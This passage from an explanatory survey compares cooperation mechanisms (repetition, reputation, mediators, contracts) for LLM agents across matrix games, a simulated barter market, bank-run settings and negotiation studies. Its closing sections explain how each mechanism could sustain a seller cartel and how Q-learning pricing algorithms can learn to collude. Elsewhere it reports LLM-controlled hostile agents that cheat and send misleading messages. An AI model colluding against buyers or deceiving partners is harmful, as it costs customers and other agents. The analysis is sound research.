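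Repetition did much worse in the Public Goods Game and the Traveler's Dilemma, partly because GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round. In the Public Goods Game, retaliating also hurts the players who contributed, which makes it harder to recover from a bad start.

In the Traveler's Dilemma, the sellers earned slightly less with either kind of reputation record than with no mechanism, although the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

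In the Stag Hunt, by contrast, reputation ranked first and contracts last. A hunter has no reason to betray a partner that hunts stag, so a mechanism only has to give each hunter grounds to expect that the other will hunt stag. A record of earlier hunts can do that. The payments in contracts are an unnecessary complication. With contracts, GPT-4o and Qwen each averaged 3.53 points, compared with 3.25 and 3.56 respectively without any mechanism.

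### What happens when better earners spread

These averages treat all six models as equally common. On a real marketplace, users would move to the models that earned more. Tewolde and colleagues imitated this with replicator dynamics, starting from equal shares and updating them 1,000 times:

new share of model i = xᵢe^(0.1uᵢ) / Σⱼ xⱼe^(0.1uⱼ).

Here xᵢ is the model's current share and uᵢ is its average payoff against the current population. The denominator keeps the shares adding up to 1. Small advantages build up quickly under this rule. If one model always earns 0.1 more than another, the ratio of its share to the other's grows by 1% per step and about 22,000-fold over 1,000 steps.

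Without a mechanism, selection lowered the average score from 0.072 to 0.021, because GPT-4o cooperated more than the others and lost out. With mechanisms, selection raised the score from 0.587 to 0.992 under repetition, from 0.695 to 1.000 under mediation, and from 0.801 to 0.999 under contracts. Tewolde and colleagues couldn't run the same calculation for reputation, where a model's payoff depends on a changing series of partners.

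No model changed how it played, so selection raised these scores by changing how common each model was. The clearest example is repetition in the Traveler's Dilemma, where the average payoff rose from 3.08 to 5, the highest average two sellers can earn. Against the final population, only Gemini with reasoning earned 5 in every repeat, while the other five models averaged between 2.67 and 4.21. A marketplace could reach a score near 1 in this way while users of most models did poorly until they switched.

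A model can also do well only because of partners that later disappear. In one run of the Public Goods Game with contracts, Qwen had the second-highest payoff when all models were equally common. By the end it had the second-lowest, and selection had almost eliminated it.

In the Stag Hunt, selection raised the average payoff from 3.67 to 5 even without a mechanism, which confirms that whether selection favors cooperation depends on the underlying game. Cooperation is already an equilibrium in that game, and enough of the models hunted stag at the start to make cooperating the better choice.

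The near-perfect scores also depend on the starting mix. Suppose a share x of agents play grim trigger in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the rest always defect, with δ = 0.8. Two grim-trigger agents average 2 points per round. When a grim-trigger agent meets a defector, it gets 0 once and then 1 in each later round, for a weighted average of 0.8, while the defector averages 1.4. Two defectors average 1. Grim trigger therefore earns more than defection when

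2x + 0.8(1 − x) > 1.4x + (1 − x), or x > 1/4.

If fewer than a quarter of the agents play grim trigger, the same selection process eliminates them and leaves only defectors. Mediation has no such threshold, because delegators earn more than defectors at any starting share.

Replicator dynamics also redistributes shares only among the six models that the researchers chose, none of which was trained to beat these mechanisms. A score of 1.000 shows that the best earners among these six cooperate with one another, but a strategy outside the set might still earn more.

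### Are contracts easier to understand?

Tewolde suggests that the mechanisms differ in *strategic legibility*, meaning how easily an agent can see what a mechanism changes and use that to make a good decision. A contract states the new payoffs. A mediator reduces the agent's final choice to whether to delegate. With a reputation record, the agent has to interpret other agents' histories, predict what they will do and work out a response.

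The models' written reasoning gives this some support. Once a contract was in force, the models used simpler reasoning to choose an action than under any other mechanism. Under reputation, they mentioned uncertainty about other players' intentions in 58% of their reasoning, far more than under the other mechanisms.

However, the Stag Hunt results suggest the opposite for the weaker models. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that contracts may have been too complicated for GPT-4o and Qwen, and warn that this could be a bigger problem in more complex games. GPT-4o also sometimes identified delegating as the dominant strategy but still chose at random.

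Another explanation is that the mechanisms require different amounts of confidence in the partner. A good contract makes cooperation the dominant strategy, so an agent that has signed does best by cooperating whatever its partner does. Cooperating is worthwhile under repetition only if the partner reciprocates, and under reputation only if strangers do. This explanation fits the overall ranking as well as legibility does.

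The results for individual games fit the incentive explanation less well. A mediator can make delegation weakly dominant in the Public Goods Game but not in the Traveler's Dilemma, yet mediation scored lower in the Public Goods Game (0.47) than in the Traveler's Dilemma (0.67). Researchers could test whether incentives or legibility matters more by describing the same contract in simple and in convoluted terms. If legibility matters most, the convoluted version should do much worse.

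### Did long records confuse the models?

The detailed record did worse than the basic one in all four dilemmas, although in theory the extra information makes it easier to judge whether a past defection was justified. Tewolde and colleagues conclude that the information, or the way they wrote it out, did more harm than good. Each game in the detailed record includes a nested list of the opponent's earlier games, and the same game can appear several times. One sample prompt covers only a few rounds but repeats several results at different levels of the list.

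The evidence for this is weaker than the main scores suggest. When the researchers varied memory length and δ in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the detailed record did better than the basic one in two of the five settings. Shorter memories helped only partly. The average payoff with the basic record was 1.49 with a memory of two rounds, 1.41 with three and 1.42 with four.

The number of rounds alone probably wasn't the problem. Liu and colleagues found that longer histories often reduced cooperation in repeated games, but cooperation usually peaked when models could see one to five rounds, a range that includes a three-round window. In 10 of their 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation stayed near or above 95% at every history length. Memory length also made little difference to repetition in Tewolde and colleagues' experiment, so something about changing partners must have made the records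 harder to use.

The models' choices suggest what went wrong. They punished defection but didn't reward cooperation. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against agents that had defected in the last round, but they were also less willing to cooperate with an agent that had just cooperated than with one that had no history. An agent therefore gained little by keeping a good record.

Their response to δ is also hard to explain by incentives. With the basic record, average payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell from 1.54 to 1.41 to 1.32 as δ rose from 0.7 to 0.8 to 0.9, even though a greater chance of future rounds should make a good reputation more valuable. With the detailed record, the pattern was less regular, but payoffs were again highest at δ = 0.7.

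First-round defection mattered too. Apart from the two Gemini configurations, the models defected in 50% to 100% of first rounds in the Public Goods Game and the Traveler's Dilemma, before they had any history to misread. Tewolde and colleagues note that when partners keep changing, a few defectors may be enough to spoil everyone's interactions. They also contrast their results with a 2001 experiment in which people gave more under indirect than direct reciprocity, but that experiment tested whether people who had received help would help someone else, not whether people would reward a good reputation.

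### The quality of the models' proposals

A mediator or contract can work only if at least one model designs a good one and the others support it. Tewolde and colleagues checked whether each proposal would make full cooperation stable.

Delegating to the proposed mediator was a Nash equilibrium 80% to 89% of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Trust Game. The rate was about 22% lower in the Traveler's Dilemma and the Public Goods Game. GPT-4o's and Qwen's mediators were likely to fail in the Traveler's Dilemma, and GPT-4o's and GPT-5.2's were likely to fail in the Public Goods Game.

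Contracts were better designed in the simpler games. They made cooperation weakly dominant 94% of the time in the Public Goods Game and 81% in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Trust Game, Claude's contracts succeeded 83% of the time, but the other models' contracts did so only 50% to 67% of the time.

The size of the payments may be one reason. To make cooperation dominant, a contract has to shift more than 1 point in the Prisoner's Dilemma and more than half a point in the Public Goods Game. In the Trust Game, it has to shift more than 10, because the owner can gain 10 points by keeping the proceeds. A payment well above what the other games require would still leave the owner better off keeping everything.

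The votes show a similar pattern. For most combinations of game and mechanism, at least one proposal won every player's approval in 70% to 90% of cases. The two exceptions were mediators in the Public Goods Game, where mediation had its lowest score, and contracts in the Trust Game, where contracts scored below both repetition and mediation. Proposal quality best explains why the mechanisms rank differently across games.

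The quality of the proposed designs explains the overall gap between contracts and mediation less well. Even after a good proposal won, GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the mediator, while players signed winning contracts more reliably. Once selection removed the models that wouldn't delegate, the two mechanisms did equally well. Giving every group the same sound mediator and the same sound contract would show how much of the difference comes from design and how much from adoption.

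### Who gains under each mechanism

Some models may have earned less than their share even where the average score is near 1. The table shows each model's score across the four dilemmas when all six models were equally common.

| Model | Repetition | Mediation | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 0.650 | 0.853 | 1.138 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 0.627 | 0.868 | 1.055 |
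| GPT-5.2 | 0.588 | 0.760 | 0.831 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.535 | 0.583 | 0.778 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.624 | 0.863 | 0.557 |
| GPT-4o | 0.496 | 0.243 | 0.450 |

Contracts had the highest average, but Claude did better under both mediation and repetition than under contracts, and GPT-4o did best under repetition. A company using a Claude agent would therefore have had reason to prefer a mediator, even though contracts produced more in total.

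Both Gemini configurations scored above 1 with contracts, more than full cooperation would have given them. Contract payments only move points between players, so the surplus came at other models' expense. Either the Gemini models collected payments from players that broke the terms, or they took advantage of players that cooperated regardless.

The payments could be large. One contract in the published prompts gives a player 18 points for one action and charges 3 for the other. If it rewarded careful work in the running example, a lone defector would lose 21 points and end with −18, while its partner would end with 21. A single mistake would transfer more than ten times what an agent earns from mutual cooperation, so an agent's results would depend heavily on how often its partners made mistakes.

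Claude's low score with contracts came from the Public Goods Game, where it averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point each player gets when nobody contributes. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice, a problem that usually disappeared after selection reduced the share of occasional defectors. However, the 0.85 average has a standard error of 0.62, so one bad repeat out of three may account for most of the loss.

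Two of the six models were configurations of Gemini 3 Flash, which could distort comparisons between models. Tewolde and colleagues therefore also used *deviation ratings*, a ranking method whose results don't change when someone adds a copy of an existing model. One of the two Gemini configurations had the best or joint-best average rank under each of the three mechanisms. These ranks can't show which mechanism is best, because the average rank of six models is always 3.5.

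### How much the ranking depends on the setup

The experiment compared one version each of repetition, mediation and contracts, and two of reputation. Tewolde stresses that other versions could rank differently. This matters most for reputation, because the models received raw histories and no shared rule for judging them. A platform could instead publish a good or bad label for each agent, as the standing rule allows. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, agents posted written messages about each other and helped in 60% to 100% of their decisions, though each model met only copies of itself. The low scores for reputation are therefore evidence against sharing raw histories without a rule for judging them, more than against reputation in general.

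Mediation and contracts benefited from a vote that left the players with a single proposal to consider. Tewolde and colleagues expect that without a vote, agents would struggle to settle on one of several similar plans. Both mechanisms might therefore score lower on a platform that lets agents choose among mediators or contract templates.

Three repeats per combination are too few to compare two particular models in a particular game. Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge this and base their conclusions on combined results. The large gaps, such as the one between contracts and either kind of reputation, appear in all four dilemmas and are unlikely to be due to chance. Smaller gaps are less certain. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, contracts beat mediation by only 0.01, while changing the memory length moved repetition's score by 0.08.

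The instruction to maximise points also affects how much each mechanism appears to add. Under that instruction, cooperation has a lot of room to rise, whereas a contract could hardly have raised the 95% cooperation that GPT-4o showed with Li and Shirado's neutral prompts. The results therefore apply less to agents whose users also care about fairness or keeping a customer.

Developers have released newer models than the six in this comparison. Agents still need a mechanism, since the later models that Kundu and colleagues tested also defected in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma when the prompt didn't mention similarity. But they reused the earlier scores for the other four mechanisms, so their study doesn't show whether those four would rank in the same order with newer models. The gap between reputation and contracts might shrink considerably if newer models read histories better, and the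 gap between repetition and contracts could narrow if fewer of them defect in the first round.

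## Do the results hold in richer settings and against hostile agents?

Contracts and mediation did best when Tewolde and colleagues compared mechanisms in matrix games, where each player picks from a short list of actions and knows every payoff. Real trade between A and B would be more complicated. They might deliver in stages, so one could take the other's work and then stop delivering. Neither would know exactly how much the other valued a translation or a contract review. They would negotiate in words over several services at once, and writing and enforcing an agreement would use computing time, which the payoffs in a matrix game don't include.

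### A market for three goods

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) simulates a market with many of these features. Eighteen agents, all running DeepSeek-V3, trade three goods for 200 rounds. Each agent can make only one good. It loses 1 point for each unit it makes and earns 3 points for each unit of the other two goods it consumes. An agent that makes two units and swaps them for one unit of each of the other goods ends the round with 3 + 3 − 2 = 4 points, while an agent that can't trade earns nothing. Stocks shrink by 20% per round, which discourages hoarding, and each agent can trade with only seven to nine neighbours.

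Agents in the market swap goods without money. One proposes a swap, and the other can accept it, reject it, or take the goods and deliver nothing. Cheating is less tempting than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the cheat usually keeps a unit that it can't consume and has to trade with someone else. Agents can also send private messages, warn the whole market, and look up their history with each partner. So even when Ng and Shen add no mechanism, agents in the market meet repeatedly and have a record of past trades, whereas agents in the matrix games without a mechanism met only once.

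Ng and Shen tested seven mechanisms, one at a time. They also added hostile agents that cheated in every trade. Four joined in round 51, four more in round 101 and eight more in round 151, which made 16 of the 34 agents hostile. The scores below are the honest agents' average points per round, summed over the rounds.

| Mechanism | What it adds | Rounds 1–50 | Rounds 151–200 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
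| Mediation | Agents vote on a mediator's plan, then decide for each trade whether to delegate | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Network rewiring | Agents drop neighbours and request new ones, using public reputation scores | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Governance | Software warns, fines and finally suspends agents that cheat often or hardly trade | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| None | – | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | Two agents sign terms for a trade, and a breach costs 6 points, paid to the victim | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
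| Reputation | A public score rises after honest trades and falls after defections | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Judicial | Victims can file complaints for 1 point and receive 3 if they win | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Costly sanctions | Any agent can spend 1 point to take 3 from another | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Mediation did well partly because it was easy to use. Delegating a trade took a single action, and agents did so in 57.8% of trades. When both sides delegated, neither could take the goods without completing its side of the trade. Mediation was also free. It gave each agent about 1.7 points more per round than the market without a mechanism, so a fee larger than that would have cancelled the benefit.

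Contracts, which ranked first in the matrix games, did slightly worse here than no mechanism. Agents rejected or ignored about 30% of the 4,817 contracts that others proposed, and broke 21% of those that came due. Ng and Shen blame the extra steps, and note that honest agents gained nothing from enforcement they would never have triggered. The fixed penalty of 6 points may also have been too small for large trades, since it equals the value of only two units.

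The claim that earnings follow trade volume is less convincing. Compared with agents that had no mechanism, those with contracts made about a fifth as many trades but earned 93% as much, and those with a mediator made a third fewer trades but earned 29% more.

Agents with sanctions earned 43% less than those with no mechanism. Ng and Shen say that agents left punishment to others, but if nobody had used the sanctions, earnings would have been about the same as with no mechanism. Agents must have lost points by punishing each other, or traded worse for some other reason, such as having more options to consider. The complaint system raises a similar puzzle, because genuine victims had good reason to file. The adjudicator checked a public record of trades, and a victim gained 2 points by winning and lost 3 if the complaint was rejected, so filing was worthwhile with at least a 60% chance of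 winning.

Governance and network rewiring did better than no mechanism, but by much less than mediation did. Governance spread earnings most evenly, with a Gini coefficient (a measure of inequality where 0 means equal earnings) of 0.068, compared with 0.221 for mediation. Ng and Shen based network rewiring on an earlier system that had raised cooperation from 0.19 to 0.85 in public goods games. In their market, rewiring raised earnings by only 12%, probably because most agents already traded honestly.

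### What hostile agents achieved

The hostile agents did little damage even without a mechanism. Honest agents earned only 11% less in the last 50 rounds than in the first 50, although almost half of the market was cheating by then. With mediation, they earned 13% more in the last 50 rounds than in the first 50. Ng and Shen describe this as recovery under attack, but they ran no comparison without hostile agents, so the honest agents may have earned more simply because they got better at trading.

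Ng and Shen then had a language model control the hostile agents and tried six versions of its instructions against the mediated market. The most damaging version combined misleading messages with a flood of bad offers and reduced honest agents' total from 1,556 to 1,350. In rounds 51 to 100, honest agents made 28.5% fewer trades with each other than when they faced the simpler attackers. Even when a mediator guarantees that both sides deliver, an agent can still refuse to trade with a partner it has learned to distrust.

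Ng and Shen call mediation robust because honest agents kept earning points under this attack. Their definition of robustness also requires a comparison with an unmediated market under the same attack, which they don't report. They also ran each condition only once. One early version of the attack raised honest agents' earnings by 14%, so chance might explain differences of that size, including every gap between no mechanism and rewiring, governance, contracts or reputation. The differences for mediation, complaints and sanctions are larger, but those results need repeating too.

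Persistent defectors also lowered cooperation in the five-round Prisoner's Dilemmas of *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (2026). The cooperation rate fell from 95.4% to 83.0% with GPT-5.5 and from 77.9% to 65.4% with GLM-4.7. These figures include the defectors, so their own moves account for part of each drop.

### Banks, loans and crowdfunding

Cheating in the market mainly hurt the victim, but in a bank run, each depositor that withdraws makes the bank less safe for everyone else. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) tested seven models in three settings of this kind, each time with copies of the same model in every role.

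In the bank run, fifteen depositors have twelve rounds to stay or withdraw. The bank pays them from its cash, then sells assets at a discount, and fails if it runs out of money. In debt rollover, eight lenders decide at different times whether to extend a loan to a borrower whose assets pay out later. In crowdfunding, a project needs pledges from fourteen of fifteen backers.

These settings resemble the Stag Hunt more than the Prisoner's Dilemma. Everyone does well if enough agents stay, but an agent that expects the others to leave should leave first. Without a mechanism, 77% of bank runs and 83% of debt rollovers ended in failure. Almost all the borrowers that failed did so before their first assets paid out.

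Fu and colleagues tried three kinds of voluntary commitment, all enforced by software. With *paid commitments*, the bank, borrower or founder offers agents money to stay. With *unpaid agreements*, the same party asks them to stay without payment, and they can leave after giving a round's notice. With *coalitions*, participants organise themselves, see one another's positions and can vote to show outsiders how much they have committed. The table gives the success rate over 35 runs, then the players' total payoff, scaled from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best possible).

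| Mechanism | Bank run | Debt rollover | Crowdfunding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23%, 0.215 | 17%, 0.168 | 77%, 0.792 |
| Paid commitments | 54%, 0.507 | 51%, 0.514 | 97%, 0.819 |
| Unpaid agreements | 71%, 0.615 | 63%, 0.627 | 86%, 0.876 |
| Coalitions | 74%, 0.737 | 57%, 0.555 | 86%, 0.921 |

Paid commitments produced the lowest total payoff of the three mechanisms because they used up the resources they were meant to protect. A promised payment counts as a debt, which brings the bank closer to failure, so banks made fewer offers. Depositors committed an average of 8.9 units with payments, compared with 10.2 under unpaid agreements and 11.9 in coalitions. Across all three settings, payments raised participants' average payoff from 0.398 to 0.688 but left the central player (the bank, borrower or founder) no better off than with no mechanism. The unpaid mechanisms almost doubled the central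 player's payoff.

A higher success rate didn't always mean a better result. When the founder could pay for commitments, the launch rate of Claude Sonnet's crowdfunding projects rose from zero to 100%, but the players' total payoff fell from 0.630 to 0.588. Backers of a failed project got their money back with interest, so failure was not very costly.

Fu and colleagues conclude that communication matters more than compensation. Their experiment can't quite show this, because the mechanisms also differ in who starts them, how agents leave and what agents can see. A cleaner test would change one feature at a time. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) does this by varying only whose past actions each agent can see. The agents are identical and can't send messages.

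When agents committed more than 45% of the funds within three rounds, 82% of runs succeeded, compared with 37% when they committed 10% or less. Early commitments probably reassured the other agents, though agents may also commit more readily when a run is already going well.

It is uncertain which of the two unpaid mechanisms, agreements or coalitions, works better. In debt rollover, agreements beat coalitions by 0.07, but the standard errors are more than twice that. Agreements still beat coalitions when Fu and colleagues retested four of the models under better or worse economic conditions. Some models gained little from any mechanism. Banks run by GPT-terra failed in all five coalition runs and in three of the five runs with each of the other mechanisms.

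### Do agents notice when the stakes change?

Contracts and fines change what each action earns, so they work only if agents respond to the change. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested whether agents respond to such changes, without adding a mechanism. In their game, six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If the group contributes fewer than 120 units in total, the players lose all their remaining units with probability p.

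Each player keeps 20 if everyone contributes a fair share of 20, and expects to keep 40(1 − p) if nobody contributes, so reaching the target is better for the group only when p is above 1/2. At p = 0, contributing loses points without helping anyone.

The original prompt hinted at an equal split and didn't state the players' goal. With that prompt, four of five models contributed even when there was no risk. Huynh and colleagues then told the models that only their own final payoff mattered. The table shows the average contribution per player.

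| Model | No risk, original prompt | No risk, goal stated | 10% risk, goal stated | 90% risk, goal stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

With a clear goal, most models stopped wasting units when there was no risk. But only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at 10% risk and a fair share at 90%. Extreme caution could explain why Claude and Gemini contributed the same amount at both levels, but not why Grok kept contributing even when there was nothing to protect. Under the original prompt, Claude, Gemini and Luna mostly answered correctly when asked separately which plan would earn more, but their contributions hardly changed with the risk.

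The models adapted a little during a game. Claude and Gemini usually stopped contributing once further contributions could no longer affect the result. Qwen typically contributed 2 units per round and then nothing in the last round, whether or not the group still needed its contribution. Groups of six Qwen agents reached the target in only 2% of games.

One such agent can make an otherwise successful group fail. Six Gemini agents always reached the target, but five Geminis and one Qwen did so in only 11 of 30 games. Groups of Claude or Grok coped better because they contributed more than the minimum. A mediator that requires every player to delegate can also fail because of one agent.

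Huynh and colleagues also found that selection can favour the agents that cause these failures. Within any one group, the agent that contributes less earns more when p is below 1, so selection favoured Qwen when the whole population was a single group of six. At 90% risk, groups reached the target in 47% of games after selection, compared with 76% when the researchers picked models at random. In a randomly mixed population of 30, selection favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk, because agents also gained from being in successful groups. Tewolde and colleagues' encouraging selection results also compare earnings across a whole population, so they may not apply where users compare agents only with their immediate partners.

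### Why the order changed

The biggest reversal is for contracts, which ranked first in the matrix games but fell below the baseline in Ng and Shen's market. The difference in setting explains part of this reversal. Models in the matrix games almost always defected without a mechanism, so contracts had plenty of room to increase cooperation. The market's agents were already fairly honest in their trades, so contracts mostly added work.

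How easy a mechanism is to use probably matters as much as whether it prevents or punishes defection. In the matrix games, agents voted once to adopt a contract. In the market, they had to negotiate a new contract for each trade, while mediation needed only one vote and then one action per trade. Ng and Shen conclude that preventing defection works better than punishing it, but their mediator was also easier to use. Testing a standing contract that covered all of an agent's trades would help separate the two explanations.

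Negotiation itself can waste value. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) ran 9,840 negotiations in which the buyer knew more about demand than the seller. The models agreed 98.9% of the time, but took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with the 1.25 predicted by theory. When delay was costly, it used up 21% to 34% of the value the two sides could have created.

The financial results fit the matrix games better. Contracts ranked last in the Stag Hunt, and Fu and colleagues' paid commitments did worst in three settings that pose a similar problem. Reputation ranked first in the Stag Hunt but below the baseline in Ng and Shen's market, where agents already had records of their own partners.

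Changing the model could also change the ranking. Without a manager or messages in Seyedin and colleagues' public goods game, Qwen never contributed, DeepSeek contributed in 64% of decisions, and Claude always contributed. Qwen agents in a market might therefore benefit more from contracts than Ng and Shen's DeepSeek agents did.

The best rules can differ between models, even on the same task. In *Artificial Institutions* (2026), Gemini agents achieved all possible gains from trade when the market collected everyone's bids and cleared them together, but 81.0% in one-to-one bargaining and only 35.2% in a continuous auction. Other models responded differently. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) tested rules under which bidding one's true value is the best strategy. Llama 4 Scout bid its true value in all 30 trials and Llama 3.1 8B in only one, although the outcome was efficient every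 time. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) also found that models differed in how truthfully they behaved under the same matching rules. These studies design markets from scratch instead of adding a mechanism to an existing game, but they show why a proof about rational agents may not predict what a particular model will do.

Poor results in a richer setting can also reflect a lack of skill. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) separated this from a failure to cooperate, using a task where agents were told to maximise the group's revenue and lost nothing by sharing information. Several models still withheld information, although they did almost perfectly when the software handled the sharing. Step-by-step instructions helped models that lacked the skill, and small bonuses helped those that withheld information.

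Behaviour in simple games can help predict behaviour in more realistic work. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) tested 41 open models in six games, then in teams that analysed data with a shared budget. Models that made more effort in a game where the lowest effort sets the group's result also wrote more accurate reports, even after accounting for general ability. But the teams had a common goal, so the result helps identify good teammates and provides little evidence about which mechanism would restrain rivals.

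### Do stronger agents exploit weaker ones?

A better model can get better terms even when nobody cheats. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded real belongings for 69 employees. The larger model, Opus 4.5, sold the same item for $2.68 more on average than the smaller Haiku 4.5, and paid $2.45 less when buying. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12.

The people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. They rated their deals about as fair as people with the stronger agent did, with average scores of 4.06 and 4.05 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. A reputation system that relies on complaints would probably miss such disadvantages.

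Enforceable contracts don't automatically protect weaker agents. In Liang and Xu's experiment, models in the weakest group accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations. The rate was 0.6% for mid-range models and zero for the strongest. Liang and Xu recommend that software check whether each side would profit before a weak model can commit.

The patience levels set for each side in the prompts had the largest influence on how the agents split the gains, accounting for 90% of the explained variation. General ability didn't always determine who got the larger share. When GPT-5.2 was the seller, replacing a GPT-5.2 buyer with the weaker GPT-5 mini cut the buyer's share from 37.9% to 35.2%. But Qwen's strongest model kept only 27% as a seller against models from other companies. An agent's owner can therefore affect its share through its instructions as well as the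 choice of model.

Contracts also left some models with far more than others in the matrix games. Ng and Shen's market doesn't test whether stronger models exploit weaker ones under mediation, because all its honest agents ran on the same model. A profit check like the one Liang and Xu propose would stop an agent from signing a loss-making contract, but would still allow one that gives A 2.9 points and B 1.1.

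## When does cooperation among agents harm others?

In the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers cooperate fully when both charge 5 instead of 2. Their customers then pay the higher price, as they would under a cartel. The payoff table lists only the sellers' earnings, so it omits the customers' losses.

Suppose each seller has one customer, who values the job at 6. The customer gains 4 when the price is 2 and 1 when it is 5. Raising the price from 2 to 5 moves 3 points from each customer to its seller, so the two sellers and their two customers still have 12 points in total.

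The total gain to buyers and sellers falls if a higher price drives customers away. Suppose the sellers can each charge 2 or 5, the work costs them nothing, and four buyers each want one job. Two buyers value the job at 6 and two at 3. Buyers go to the cheaper seller, or split evenly if the prices match.

| Prices | Sellers' earnings | Buyers' total gain | Everyone's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge 2 | 4, 4 | 10 | 18 |
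| One charges 2, the other 5 | 8, 0 | 10 | 18 |
| Both charge 5 | 5, 5 | 2 | 12 |

For the sellers this is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Charging 2 is each seller's dominant strategy, but both prefer the outcome where both charge 5. In that outcome the sellers together gain 2 points and the buyers lose 8. The total falls by 6 because the two buyers who value the job at 3 no longer buy it. On the scale that Tewolde and colleagues use to compare mechanisms, the cartel would score 1 and competition would score 0, although the cartel reduces the total by a third.

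*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways that interactions among agents can go wrong. In *miscoordination*, agents with the same goal fail to work together. In *conflict*, agents with different goals fail to cooperate, as A and B do in their one-time swap. In *collusion*, agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as in a market. A mechanism that resolves a conflict between two sellers can therefore produce collusion against their buyers.

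Collusion usually means secret cooperation at someone else's expense, often in breach of a law or rule. Hammond and colleagues explain why these features are less reliable signs of collusion when the agents are software. A simple pricing algorithm has no obvious intent, existing law may not cover what it does, and agents may coordinate without anything people would recognise as communication.

### How each mechanism can support a cartel

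The theorem behind the four main mechanisms covers any outcome that every player prefers to an equilibrium. This includes the cartel outcome, because the buyers aren't players and so don't have to prefer it.

With *retaliation*, a seller that undercuts its rival gains 3 points once, then loses 1 point in every later round if the rival responds by always charging 2. Grim trigger therefore sustains the high price when the continuation probability is at least 3/4. Sellers that reprice every hour are almost certain to meet again, so they are well above that threshold.

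*Shared records* of past prices help sellers collude even when they keep facing different rivals. Under the standing rule, later rivals could punish a seller that broke the cartel without losing their own good standing. Buyers use the same records to find the cheapest seller, so a platform can't hide them without hurting buyers.

A *common mediator* could be a pricing service that sets a price of 5 when both sellers delegate to it and 2 when only one does. Delegating is weakly dominant, as in the swap. If the rival delegates, a seller earns 5 by delegating and at most 4 otherwise. If the rival doesn't, delegating earns as much as the seller's best reply. Joint delegation is also stable against both sellers refusing together, which is a strength in the swap but protects the cartel here.

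*Side payments* also work. If a seller that undercuts its rival must pay the rival more than 4 points, charging 5 becomes the dominant strategy. A court would normally refuse to enforce such a contract, but software holding the sellers' deposits could enforce it like any other.

Tewolde and colleagues' results for the Traveler's Dilemma can be read as a measure of how well each mechanism supports price-fixing. The lower of the two sellers' prices averaged about 2.2 without a mechanism, 4.0 with mediation and 4.1 with contracts. But the models saw only coded actions and had no buyers to consider, so the results don't show whether they would knowingly fix prices. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their methods could support collusion and recommend using them with caution.

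### Algorithms that learned to charge more

Sellers can also reach high prices without anyone adding a mechanism, because they already compete with each other repeatedly. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues showed in simulations that pricing algorithms using *Q-learning*, a standard trial-and-error method, can learn to sustain high prices by punishing rivals that cut theirs.

Evidence also comes from a real market, German petrol stations, where pricing software spread from 2017. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by Assad and colleagues, which found that adoption raised margins by 28% where two stations competed. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) cites the 2024 version, which found that margins rose only where several competitors used the software. Collusion would produce that pattern, whereas software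 that only predicted demand better should have helped a lone adopter too.

Bertrand and colleagues, who include Calvano, proved how such learning can happen. A Q-learner keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the long-run value of taking action a after outcome s in the previous round. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, then updates that estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

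Here r is the payoff it has just received, s′ is the new outcome, α is the speed of learning and γ is the weight on the future. In the simplest version of the proof, the agents never explore at random, and they learn to cooperate in three steps:

1. Both agents start by always defecting, and their estimate for defecting moves towards what permanent defection earns. If their initial estimate for cooperating after mutual defection is higher than this, they eventually try it.
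2. They now cooperate after mutual defection but still defect after mutual cooperation, so they alternate between the two. The estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation falls until cooperating looks better.
3. From then on they cooperate whenever both did the same thing in the previous round, and otherwise defect. This strategy is called *Pavlov*.

No step requires the agents to exchange messages or be told to collude. Bertrand and colleagues extended the proof to agents that sometimes explore and found similar behaviour in experiments with neural networks.

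The proof assumes that both players act from a single shared table of estimates, so it doesn't cover two companies whose algorithms learn separately. It also requires the initial estimates to be optimistic enough. Pavlov punishes a defection for only one round, so it is stable only if the gain from defecting is smaller than the discounted loss from that round of punishment. This condition fails in the running example, where one round of punishment is never enough, and for the two sellers above, who gain 3 by defecting and lose 1 when punished.

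### Language models as sellers

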